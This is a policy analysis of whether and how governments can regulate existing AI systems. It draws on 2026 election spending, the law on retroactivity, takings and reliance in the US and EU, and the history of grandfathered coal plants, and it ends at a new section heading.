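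AI super PACs then became more cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest share of that, more than $4 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan also reported.

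The crypto industry also did badly. It spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, two years after taking credit for his defeat, but he won. Its main network, Fairshake, could still report a success rate of about 92%. According to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, this was because the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

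These results don't prove that campaign money has become ineffective. Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so some Republicans backed by AI money may have lost for unrelated reasons. Other large donors also failed that night, including Elon Musk, whose preferred candidate lost in Texas, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026). AI and crypto money also did much better in primaries, which decide who gets a seat when one party is sure to win it. In the seats covered by White's election-night tally in *Election results*, 72% of their primary spending was on the winning side.

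Several states passed AI laws despite the industry's spending. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois legislators also voted to require independent audits of certain large developers, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association.

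States regulated AI even though President Trump had warned them not to. But legislators retreated from broader bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for biased systems, after governors vetoed or derailed them as too hard on the industry (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

So far, Callander seems to have been too pessimistic about how quickly AI companies would gain control of policy. The companies had money, but the public disliked their message, and voters near proposed data centres had an easy way to vote against them. The industry also split into opposing camps without any government having to divide it.

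Transparency and reporting duties have almost no effect on users, so users have no reason to resist them. But if a legislature tried to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people use, those people could give the industry the large number of supporters and the sympathetic message it lacked in 2026.

### How likely must later action be?

Whether a government should wait depends heavily on how likely it is to still be able to act later. The following calculation uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of the three models. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that an AI system will cause harm of 100, and a rule that prevents the harm costs 20. If the government waits, it learns for certain whether the danger is real, but the delay adds harm of 5 if it is. Let r be the probability that the government can still pass the rule after waiting.

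Acting now costs 20 whether or not the system is dangerous. Waiting costs nothing if the system is safe. If it is dangerous, waiting costs 25 when the rule passes and 100 when it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

0.3 × (25r + 100(1 − r)) = 30 − 22.5r

Waiting leads to a smaller average loss than acting now when r, the probability that the government can act later, is above about 0.44. The average loss from waiting would be 7.5 if the government were certain that it could act later, and 30 if it had no chance of doing so.

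Callander argues that r falls while the government learns. Suppose r starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 a year. If the evidence takes four years to arrive, r will be 0.5 and the government should wait. If it takes five years, r will be 0.4 and the government should act now.

Faster adoption, which Gans favours in many cases, wouldn't necessarily change this. If it halved the time needed to gather evidence but also made r fall twice as fast, r would still be 0.4 when the evidence arrived. Faster adoption improves the odds only if it speeds up the build-up of evidence more than the build-up of political power.

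A rule for an existing system may also become more expensive as people come to depend on the product. If the rule would cost 40 later instead of 20, waiting is cheaper only when r is above about 0.61.

All of these figures assume that the early rule works. A rule that legislators write before they understand the harm may miss it, for example by testing new models when the damage comes from the way insurers use old ones. Suppose there is some chance that the early rule turns out to be useless. The government then needs a second rule, with the same costs and the same r as if it had waited. In the original example, where a later rule still costs 20, this makes waiting more attractive:

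| Chance that the early rule is useless | Waiting is cheaper if r is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| One in three | 0 |

An early rule can also change the chance of passing a later one. If r, the chance that a second attempt succeeds, is 0.3 and the early rule has a 20% chance of being useless, the expected loss is 23.25 from waiting and 24.65 from acting now, so waiting is slightly better. If the early rule also sets up a capable agency, as in Callander's first remedy, r might rise to 0.9. The expected loss from acting now would then fall to 21.95, making it the better choice. If the early rule instead wrote the leading firms' technical standard into law and made correction impossible, the expected loss from acting now would be 26.

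Governments can also avoid a badly designed early rule by making firms pay for harm after it occurs. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that such liability often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Firms that expect to pay consider possible harm when they choose a technology, and the government doesn't have to guess which one is dangerous. Liability gives weaker protection when the harm could exceed what a firm can pay. An industry with enough power to block a rule might also win immunity from lawsuits.

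The right value of r depends on what the government might want to do later. It can be fairly high for a hosted model, where the main obstacles are political. If the government might need to remove an open-weight model, r is close to zero once many people have downloaded the files, even if every legislator supports removal. In that case, under the original numbers, the government should act before the model's release unless there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rule would be useless.

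## Checking which expectations the law protects

A government with the votes to regulate an existing system can still lose in court. Providers will argue that they built the system under the old rules, and users may argue that they arranged their work around it. Lawyers say that people have a reliance interest when they made choices expecting the old rules, or a product's availability, to continue. Courts in the United States and the European Union protect these interests less than many people assume. The outcome depends heavily on whether the new rule covers what people did before it started to apply or what they do afterwards.

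### Past conduct and future use

The leading American case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf was sexually harassed at work. While her case was on appeal, Congress passed a law that let victims of deliberate discrimination sue for damages, and she asked the courts to apply it to her. The Supreme Court refused because, although such discrimination was already illegal, the new law would have increased her employer's liability for past conduct.

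The Court defines a rule as retroactive if it "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". It might take away a right that someone had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or add duties to a finished transaction. A rule that merely upsets people's plans is not retroactive. The Court gave the example of a state that bans gambling after someone has begun to build a casino. The builder may lose a fortune, but the ban is not retroactive because it applies only to future gambling.

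Justice Antonin Scalia had made a similar distinction six years earlier, in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). In 1984, the US health department had issued a rule that cut payments to hospitals for treatment they had already given, and it wanted the difference back. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the department had no power to do this. In a separate opinion, Scalia distinguished primary retroactivity, which changes the past legal consequences of past actions, from secondary retroactivity, which changes only their future consequences. A new tax on future trust income, for instance, is secondary because it may make existing trusts less worthwhile but doesn't tax what they have already earned.

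Scalia thought agencies generally couldn't make rules of the first kind but could make rules of the second. He warned, however, that a court may strike down a rule of the second kind as arbitrary if it unreasonably makes a large investment worthless and the investor had relied on the previous rule.

A rule that governs from next January how an insurer's AI software handles claims resembles the gambling ban, while a fine for how a provider trained the underlying model in 2022 resembles the demand for refunds from hospitals.

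### Clear wording and due process

American courts presume that a law isn't retroactive unless Congress has clearly said it is. This forces legislators to decide openly whether the benefits of retroactivity are worth the unfairness. In Landgraf's case, Congress had avoided that decision. A 1990 bill had expressly covered earlier cases, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, partly for that reason, and the version passed in 1991 omitted that wording.

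Agencies face a stricter version of the requirement. Under *Bowen*, an agency can make a retroactive rule only if Congress has expressly given it that power. A general authority to "make rules for the safe use of AI" would not be enough.

Some retroactive laws are unconstitutional even when they clearly state that they apply to past conduct. The Constitution forbids Congress and the states to punish people under a criminal law passed after they acted. The Court in *Landgraf* also warned that imposing punitive damages retroactively would raise a serious constitutional question, because such damages resemble criminal penalties.

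Other retroactive laws must satisfy due process, which requires the government to have a legitimate and rational reason for applying the law retroactively. The reason for the law itself may not be enough. Courts have usually accepted the government's reason. The 1980 Superfund law made companies pay to clean up hazardous waste, including waste they had dumped legally. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011) finds that judges were largely untroubled by it.

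The main exception is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Eastern had stopped mining coal itself in 1965. In 1992 Congress ordered it to help pay for the health care of retired miners who had worked for it, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. The Supreme Court struck down the charge by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the government had taken Eastern's property without compensation. The fifth, Anthony Kennedy, rejected that argument because the law didn't take any particular asset, but he thought the charge violated due process. Companies then tried to use the decision to challenge Superfund, but Huber reports that the appeals courts turned them down. *Eastern* therefore seems to protect companies only from unusually heavy charges for conduct in the distant past.

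### Compensation for taken property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts sometimes treat a regulation as a taking even though the owner keeps the property. They usually apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The test has three factors:

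- The first is how much money the owner loses.
- The second is how far the rule interferes with expectations on which the owner reasonably based an investment.
- The third is the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a seizure of land or an ordinary adjustment of burdens for the public good.

The terminal's owner lost, partly because it could keep running a railway station as before. Most owners lose such claims, and in a sample that Huber cites, they won 9.8%. An owner is more likely to win if a regulation eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, because courts may then find a taking without weighing the three factors.

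AI companies have an unusual amount to gain from this part of the law. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, points out that a trade secret is often the only legal protection for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Copyright requires a human author, and patents don't cover abstract ideas. Unlike a patent, a trade secret ends once the public knows it.

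Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law, AB 2013, which has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The law covers models released as far back as January 2022. xAI says the requirement destroys its trade secrets.

In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) applies the *Penn Central* factors to xAI's claim and finds it weak on most of them. A high-level summary probably gives away little of value, and the public has some interest in knowing about biases and personal data. xAI also couldn't reasonably have assumed that a new industry would stay unregulated.

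xAI's strongest argument is that the law covers models released before it existed. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a developer is free to refuse. But Hattingh concedes that a developer that released a model in 2022 can no longer refuse. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, also thinks that covering earlier models strengthens a takings claim. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to show that a summary must reveal anything valuable.

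A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeal court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Developers have to publish the summaries in the meantime.

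### When an agency changes its position

Agencies, unlike Congress, must also explain why they are abandoning an earlier policy. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) arose after the US broadcasting regulator began to treat isolated swear words on television as indecent, having tolerated them for years. The Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge such a change and give good reasons for it, but doesn't have to prove the new policy better than the old one. The reasons must be more detailed if the new policy contradicts the agency's earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

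In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), an agency failed this test. For more than thirty years the labor department had accepted that car dealers did not have to pay their service advisers overtime, and dealers had designed their pay arrangements around that. In 2011 the department reversed itself with almost no explanation. The Supreme Court refused to give the new rule any weight.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), individuals had relied on the old policy. The government had ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. They had enrolled in degree courses, started careers and bought homes. The government replied that it had told them from the start that the programme gave them no rights. The Court thought this might weaken their claim but did not excuse the department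 from considering their interests. The department could still have ended the programme after weighing those interests, perhaps giving people longer to prepare.

The Court returned to the subject in 2025 in an e-cigarette case, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*. In all of these cases, an agency had done or said something that people could rely on. A provider that relied only on the absence of AI rules has a weaker argument.

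### Legal certainty and legitimate expectations in the EU

EU law reaches similar results through two general principles, legal certainty and the protection of legitimate expectations, which judges can also use against the EU's own legislators. Legal certainty means people must be able to know the rules before they act. In *Racke* (1979), a dispute over charges on imported wine, the EU's Court of Justice held that a measure normally can't take effect before it is published. It allowed exceptions where the measure's purpose requires them and the measure respects the legitimate expectations of the people affected.

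The leading case on legitimate expectations is *Mulder* (1988). Mulder, a Dutch dairy farmer, had accepted a European payment to stop delivering milk for five years. By the time he returned, the Community had introduced milk quotas based on deliveries in a year when he had made none, so he got no quota. The Court held the regulation invalid to the extent that it denied him one, because it penalised him for joining an official scheme. But the Court also said he could not expect to resume production under the same conditions as before.

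A business therefore has a strong claim if the authorities encouraged it to do something and then penalised it for doing so, but a weak one if it just assumed that a rule would last. Suppose a regulator invites hospitals to try an AI triage tool for two years, then denies a licence to any hospital that has used an uncertified tool. The hospitals could rely on *Mulder* to challenge the refusal, but not to avoid certification in future.

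### Three rules for AI

The easiest rule to defend is one that gives providers of hosted chatbots new duties. Suppose that from next January every provider must check users' ages and keep safety logs. Each conversation after that date is new conduct, even if the model is three years old. In the United States, an agency with ordinary rulemaking powers could impose these duties, and a provider would struggle to show a taking because it could still sell the service. To claim a protected expectation in the EU, a provider would need a specific assurance that the rules would not change. The most likely legal problem is the starting date, since a duty that nobody could meet in time might be unreasonable.

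Even a ban on one function of an existing product needn't be retroactive. In August 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that produce fake nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, but its only constitutional argument was free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months before suing. xAI appealed, and in October gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that the company had blocked enforcement. The case suggests that free speech may be a bigger obstacle than reliance for some AI rules.

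Penalizing a provider for data it collected lawfully years ago is much harder to defend. US law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both rule out a criminal penalty. A large civil fine might also fail, because its purpose is to punish. Congress could perhaps make providers compensate the people whose data they used, if it said so clearly and kept the sums reasonable. Superfund is a precedent, and *Eastern* suggests where the limit lies.

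Legislators can usually get much of what they want by regulating the present use of the data. They could charge providers a monthly fee for continuing to offer a model trained on it, or require them to remove personal details from the model's answers. A provider could avoid the fee by withdrawing the model, so the fee would apply to something it chose to do after the law passed. If the fee were so high that no provider could pay it, a court might well treat it as a retroactive penalty.

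An order to destroy a trained model is hard for a different reason. It applies to the future, since nobody may keep or run the model from then on, but it wipes out the whole value of something that may have cost billions of dollars to make. The dispute would therefore be about compensation.

The result could depend on what a court counts as the property. If a rule wipes out the value of a $2 billion model owned by a $40 billion company, the company has lost 100% of the model but only 5% of its business. In *Penn Central* the Court looked at the owner's whole site, not just the air above the station, an approach that favours the government. It is also unclear whether the rule on total loss applies to anything except land. Two judges disagreed about this in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which an appeal court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients.

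The government would have a further defence if the model was dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down healthy-looking cedar trees, without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that was ruining nearby apple orchards. That reasoning arguably applies even more strongly to a model that can help people make biological weapons, but less strongly to one that only fails a new accuracy standard, especially if the provider could fix it or keep it for research. European judges would probably consider such alternatives too, because the principle of proportionality requires a government to choose the mildest measure that works. The order is easier to defend if the provider broke the law to build the model, as in the cases where American regulators have ordered deletion.

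Musser advises including a procedure for claiming compensation in disclosure rules, and the same advice applies here. The Massachusetts law had no such procedure, so the court struck down the whole statute. In *Monsanto*, pesticide companies first had to arbitrate the value of their data, and the Supreme Court accepted this arrangement. With a similar procedure, a government that misjudged the law would probably have to pay for the model but could keep the order.

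### Whether expectations deserve relief

Legislators can give existing systems more protection than courts require, and they often do. The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow argued against this in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Investors take many risks, such as a rival inventing something better, and governments don't compensate them when they lose. Kaplow saw no reason to treat the risk of a new law differently. If investors expect compensation or an exemption, they have less reason to anticipate reform.

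Suppose a provider can earn 100 by training a model on unchecked personal data, but will have to spend 60 on rebuilding the model if a privacy law arrives. Or it can check the data first and earn 80 whether or not the law arrives. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of the law, the unchecked model has an expected return of 70, so the provider will check the data. If it expects an exemption, the unchecked model is worth 100, so the provider won't check.

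The argument is weaker when nobody could have foreseen the law. If the provider had put the chance of the law at 5%, it would have expected 97 from the unchecked model and chosen it with or without relief. In this example, the prospect of relief changes the provider's choice only if it thinks the law has more than a one-in-three chance.

Defenders of relief usually begin with fairness. A firm that built its factory to the legal standard of the day has done nothing wrong, so the government shouldn't make it rebuild. Huber replies that this argument, taken to its limit, would prevent any change in the law. The argument also gives no way to decide when reliance begins. If a firm with a finished factory deserves protection, it is hard to explain why a firm that has just drawn up plans doesn't.

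Another defence is that investors who fear sudden losses will invest less or demand higher returns. Kaplow would answer that investors should hesitate to fund something a good reform would make worthless. His answer is convincing only if governments change the rules for good reasons. The Court in *Landgraf* worried that legislators might use retroactive laws to punish unpopular groups, and no investor can prepare for that by building a safer product. Investment can also justify some delay when altering an old product costs much more than designing a new one correctly. The economist Steven Shavell has made this comparison into a test.

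The political defence is that a reform may not pass unless existing firms get something. Environmental groups have often accepted exemptions for this reason, and Huber thinks politics explains the amount of relief in American environmental law better than fairness or efficiency does. But exemptions can do serious harm, because they give established firms an advantage over newcomers with cleaner products. Voters also don't always support generous treatment. In 2004 Oregon's voters approved compensation for owners who lost money through land-use rules, then cut the scheme back in 2007 after a surge of building on farmland.

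For AI, Kaplow's argument against providers seems stronger than the fairness argument for them. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, so companies that later built chatbots knew regulation was likely. They couldn't know the details, which is a reason to give them time to comply. Hattingh adds that expectations become harder to disturb once the law has protected them for a while, so legislators who intend to require disclosure have reason to say so early.

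### Providers' claims and users' claims

Users have a weaker legal position than providers but often a better moral one. Someone who uses a hosted model owns no part of it and usually has only a contract that lets the provider change or retire the service. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite users' protests, and users who could not stop a company from retiring a model would find it hard to show that the government must keep one available. Firms and individuals that have downloaded an open-weight model have a stronger legal position, because they hold copies and may have spent money adapting them. An order to delete those copies could give them a takings claim.

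Users of hosted models get most of their protection from administrative law. If an agency approves a triage tool and later wants to withdraw its approval, *Regents* gives hospitals that use the tool a good argument that the agency must first consider their reliance on it. Unlike a provider that claims a taking, the hospitals would be asking for time rather than money.

Kaplow's argument also applies less to users, because most of them couldn't have made the product safer. A patient in the emergency department couldn't have arranged a fallback either, but some businesses could have, so the argument still partly applies to them. The insurer that used software to settle its claims could have kept a few experienced claims handlers, and it will have less reason to do so if it expects a long exemption whenever the rules change.

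Providers have an incentive to present their users' claims as their own. A regulator should assess users' claims separately from the provider's, because the measures that protect users may do nothing for the provider. The hospital in the earlier example needed two months to retrain its nurses. After those two months, its dependence on the triage tool is no longer a reason to let the provider keep selling a tool that fails the safety standard.

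## Whether to exempt existing systems: the record of coal plants

A legislature that could lawfully apply a new standard to existing systems may still choose to exempt them. Economists call this vintage-differentiated regulation, in which newer products face stricter rules than older ones. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, finds it throughout American law, in rules on air and water pollution, car safety, workplaces and buildings. The everyday name, grandfathering, comes from American states that put up barriers to voting but waived them for people whose grandparents had been eligible, nearly all of them white.

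One practical argument for exempting existing products is that retrofitting them, or altering them to comply with a standard, usually costs more than designing new ones to meet it. Another, which Bushnell and Wolfram make in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2006), is that exemption gives the owners of existing products less reason to fight the law. Stavins gives the example of Californian car owners, who in the 1960s defeated a plan to make them fit pollution controls to cars they already had. Future buyers could not organise in the same way, so regulators concentrated on new cars.

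### Shavell's test

Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, turns the argument about cost into a calculation. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from exhaust gas, five years ago, and a better and cheaper one is now on sale. A new factory should install the new scrubber. The old factory would also have to pay full price for it, but would gain only the improvement over its existing scrubber.

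In one of Shavell's examples, a firm's existing safety device leaves a 7% risk of an accident that would do $700,000 of harm. A new device that cuts the risk to 5% costs $20,000 but reduces the expected harm by only $14,000, so the firm should keep the old one. If an accident would do $900,000 of harm, a $22,000 device that cuts the risk to 4% is worth buying, because it reduces the expected harm by $27,000.

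Other costs can reverse these answers. If the firm in the first case has to spend $9,000 to keep its old device working, replacing the device costs only $11,000 more than keeping it, and the firm should replace it. If the firm in the second case must spend $8,000 to remove the old device, the total cost is $30,000 and exemption becomes the better choice. But if that firm is rebuilding the factory anyway and removal costs only $1,000, it should replace the device. This is why many laws end an exemption when the owner carries out a major renovation.

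Shavell's argument applies only to precautions that last. A factory that inspects its tanks for leaks pays for each inspection as it happens. An old factory can therefore inspect more often as cheaply as a new one, and there is no reason to exempt it. A rule about how developers train an AI model affects a lasting choice, because complying may mean training the model again. A rule that requires a provider to log requests, or an insurer to have a person review rejected claims, mostly affects continuing work, so the case for exempting existing systems from it is much weaker.

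Kaplow objected that firms which expect an exemption won't prepare for reform. Shavell replies that this expectation can't distort a firm's choice of scrubber if the law already dictates which one to install. The reply is less convincing for AI, because most developers built their models before any law told them how. Shavell also accepts that the prospect of an exemption can lead firms to start a harmful activity early, and counts this as a reason to exempt less often.

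For a system that will stay in use for several years, a regulator can reduce Shavell's analysis to a rough test: require a retrofit when

yearly harm avoided × remaining years of use > cost of the retrofit

If a retrofit costs 50 and avoids harm of 20 a year, the avoided harm equals the cost after 2.5 years. Exempting the system is right only if it will remain in use for less time than that.

For some products, a permanent exemption passes this test. Shavell gives the example of a house that stands 30 feet from a road when a new rule requires 50. Moving it would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the main benefit would be a better view, which is worth little each year. Zoning laws therefore tend to exempt such houses permanently, but they often require existing owners to put up safety fences or connect to a sewer, because those changes cost less and do more good.

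The test is hard to use because exempting a plant can change its remaining years of use. A plant that would have closed in two years qualifies for exemption. If its owner then keeps it open for six years because of the exemption, the exemption saves a cost of 50 but allows 120 of avoidable harm. Something like this happened with American coal plants.

### The exemption for coal plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national limits on pollution from new power plants. Large coal boilers whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Sulphur dioxide damages the lungs and causes acid rain. The states continued to regulate older boilers, generally more leniently.

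Operators could meet the 1970 limit by burning lower-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress made the rules much stricter through a permit programme called New Source Review. Large new boilers had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release, which in practice required a scrubber. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. For a boiler more than six times as large, a scrubber cost $65 million to $162 million, so the exemption was worth the most to owners of small boilers, relative to the boilers' size.

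Legislators expected the exemption to matter less over time because they thought plants would close after about 30 years of operation. Senator Howard Baker told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within the next 5 to 20 years. If every boiler had closed at 30, none of those running in 1977 would have been left by 2008, but Bialek and colleagues found that more than 40% of them were still running in 2018.

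### Maintenance or rebuilding

Congress had tried to stop owners from rebuilding old plants to keep them running. An existing plant also had to go through New Source Review if its owner made a major modification that significantly increased its emissions. Routine maintenance was exempt, and the government and the industry spent decades arguing about what counted as routine maintenance.

The first important case began when Wisconsin Electric proposed to overhaul several coal units. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided the work was not routine, and a court upheld its interpretation in 1990. The agency then did little to enforce the rule against other companies until the late 1990s. In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work that went back 15 to 20 years. The department wanted them to install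 modern controls or shut the plants, and to pay up to $27,500 for each day of violation.

The utilities replied that replacing steam tubes and turbine blades was ordinary upkeep, but some evidence suggested otherwise. A representative of Duke Energy admitted that by the late 1980s some of its exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. Rather than close them, Duke replaced or redesigned boiler parts between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

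But the rule could also discourage useful work. In 2000 Detroit Edison planned to fit new turbine blades that would have made two units more efficient and reliable. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification. To avoid installing new pollution controls, the company agreed to limit the plant's output to its earlier level.

In 2003, under President George W. Bush, the EPA decided to treat replacement work as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in one year. An owner could in principle have rebuilt an entire plant in five years without losing the exemption. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2006. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that the Bush administration's looser policy encouraged some worthwhile modernisation but discouraged other modernisation that would have happened without it, because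 owners who are free to renovate old plants have less reason to build new ones.

Shavell thinks an increase in emissions was the wrong test for ending a plant's exemption. Even an overhaul that doesn't increase emissions can make it cheap to add a scrubber, because the plant has already shut down and engineers are on site. If the aim is to retrofit plants when that is cheapest, such an overhaul should end the exemption. Shavell concedes that officials may struggle to determine the true cost of a retrofit at each plant, but thinks the effort may be worthwhile for power plants because so much is at stake at each one.

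Enforcement eventually removed many exemptions. Bialek and colleagues cite a count of 275 boilers that lost them through settlements between 1999 and 2015. The earliest of these settlements came more than 20 years after Congress created the programme.

### How exemption keeps old products in use

Owners can delay replacement without breaking any rule. An owner will normally replace a plant once it costs more to run each year than a new one would cost, including loan repayments. Suppose an old plant costs 60 a year to run, rising by 4 each year, and a new one would cost 80 a year. The owner will replace the old plant after five years, or after ten if a strict rule for new plants raises their cost to 100 a year.

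The delay can make pollution worse for a time. Suppose the old plant emits 10 a year, an ordinary new plant emits 6, and a new plant that meets the strict rule emits 1:

| | No rule | Strict rule, old plant exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner replaces the old plant | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| Emissions over the first 10 years | 80 | 100 |
| Emissions in each later year | 6 | 1 |

Total emissions under the strict rule stay higher until the fourteenth year. Stavins explains that this is most likely to be a serious problem for things that wear out slowly, such as power plants and buildings, because the "short term" can last for decades. In the research he reviews, exemptions delay replacement and make pollution control more expensive overall, but only some studies find that pollution got worse.

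Exemption also protects established firms from new competitors. A rule that applies only to new plants raises the cost of entering the market, so existing firms can charge more without attracting rivals. Stavins argues that firms may therefore support strict standards for new plants, especially if they have no plans to expand. Legislators also have reason to like exemptions, because most of the cost falls on factories that nobody has built yet. Exempting existing plants to win their owners' consent can thus leave those owners better off than if there had been no law.

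The same could happen with AI. Under the security test from the first section, a start-up would have to pay for testing before selling its first model, while OpenAI and Google could keep selling their existing models. Their advantage would shrink as they released new models, which would also need the test. It would last much longer if the exemption covered everything they sold under an existing name.

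### What the studies measured

Economists have struggled to measure the effect of the coal exemption because the exempt plants were also older. Older plants tend to run less and close sooner anyway, so simply comparing them with newer plants is misleading.

Bushnell and Wolfram studied which generating units closed between 1981 and 2002. Units in counties that failed the national ozone standard were about three times as likely to close as similar units elsewhere. The exemption should have had the opposite effect, because new plants faced tougher requirements in counties that failed national air-quality standards, so keeping an exempt old plant open should have been worth more there. But the difference in closures was smaller where many other counties in the same state also failed, which would have made it harder to build a replacement nearby. Bushnell and Wolfram call their evidence on closures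 "intriguing, but not conclusive".

The researchers also studied the government's stricter enforcement of New Source Review between 1998 and 2002. Coal plants without scrubbers risked having to install them if they made a major modification. Plants that already had scrubbers faced much less risk, so they served as a comparison group. In the researchers' preferred comparison, capital spending at the plants without scrubbers fell by 6.1% relative to the others, though some of their other calculations showed no significant change. Data on nearly 900 generating units showed no loss of fuel efficiency, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a loss of even 1%. At least over a few years, this result counts against the industry's warning that strict enforcement would make plants less efficient.

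In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) simulated what would have happened without the exemption. In the model, the owner of each boiler decides every year whether to replace it, what kind of boiler to build, whether to add a scrubber and which coal to burn. Heutel fitted the model to data from 1985 to 1995 on about 1,800 boilers a year, of which around 85% were exempt from the national limits for new plants. In the simulation, ending the exemption in 1985 would have made sulphur dioxide emissions in 1995 60% lower, mainly because owners would have replaced old coal boilers with gas or oil ones.

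When Heutel changed the model so that owners could not switch fuels, ending the exemption still cut emissions by about 55%, because many more owners installed scrubbers. But the cut was only about 5% when he modeled the rule as a charge on a boiler's total emissions instead of its emissions per unit of fuel. Owners could then comply by running old boilers less, so fewer of them built cleaner ones. Heutel considers this version less realistic, because the actual limits applied to emissions per unit of fuel. Even so, a result that can drop from 60% to 5% when the assumptions change needs support from other evidence.

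In the model, a stricter rule can also reduce pollution even if it delays replacement. When Heutel made the standard for new boilers 10% tougher and kept the exemption, owners of exempt boilers replaced fewer of them. Emissions were still 10% lower, because owners built fewer new coal boilers.

Bialek and colleagues had the most detailed data, covering 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017. They also compiled most states' sulphur rules to separate the effect of New Source Review from that of local regulation. After allowing for differences in age, size, location and other rules, they found that exempt boilers ran for 787 more hours a year (about 33 days) than non-exempt ones. They also emitted more sulphur dioxide per hour of operation and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to close in any given year.

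An effect of 1.5 percentage points a year accumulates. If it held steady for 20 years, about a quarter of the exempt boilers still running at the end would have closed without the exemption.

The same study estimates that without the exemption, about 500 of these boilers would have emitted some 1.5 million fewer tons of sulphur dioxide in 1998, a cut of nearly a third. Bialek and colleagues value the damage from the extra pollution at $65 billion in that year and a little over $10 billion in 2017, in 2000 prices. These sums could be too high because the researchers multiplied a very large change in pollution by the estimated damage from one additional ton, or too low because they leave out every other pollutant.

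These results depend heavily on the adjustments for age and other differences. Without them, exempt boilers appeared to run less and close more often than newer ones. The estimated effects were also smaller in comparisons of only boilers that entered service around the same time. The effect on running hours disappeared after about 2010, when gas became cheap and new environmental rules arrived.

| Study | Effect of exemption on plant life | Sulphur dioxide without the exemption |
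| --- | --- | --- |
| Bushnell and Wolfram | Possibly longer where replacement was hard | Not estimated |
| Heutel | Longer, because owners delayed replacement | 60% lower after ten years, but 5% in one version |
| Bialek and colleagues | Closure 1.5 points less likely each year | About a third lower in 1998; "up to 70%" elsewhere in the paper |

The figure of up to 70% may refer to later years, when the boilers emitted much less in total. The gap between a third and Heutel's 60% is easier to explain. Heutel modelled the 1970 limits, while Bialek and colleagues studied the stricter 1977 programme. By 1998, many old plants also needed permits under a national trading scheme for sulphur dioxide. Bialek and colleagues also assumed that coal plants would have produced the same amount of electricity either way, which excludes the switch to gas and oil that drives Heutel's main result. They think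 this assumption makes their estimate too low.

The studies leave little doubt that the exemption increased pollution, but their estimates of how much differ. A cut of about a third seems the better working figure, because it depends less on assumptions about what owners would have built instead.

### Whether AI models retire sooner

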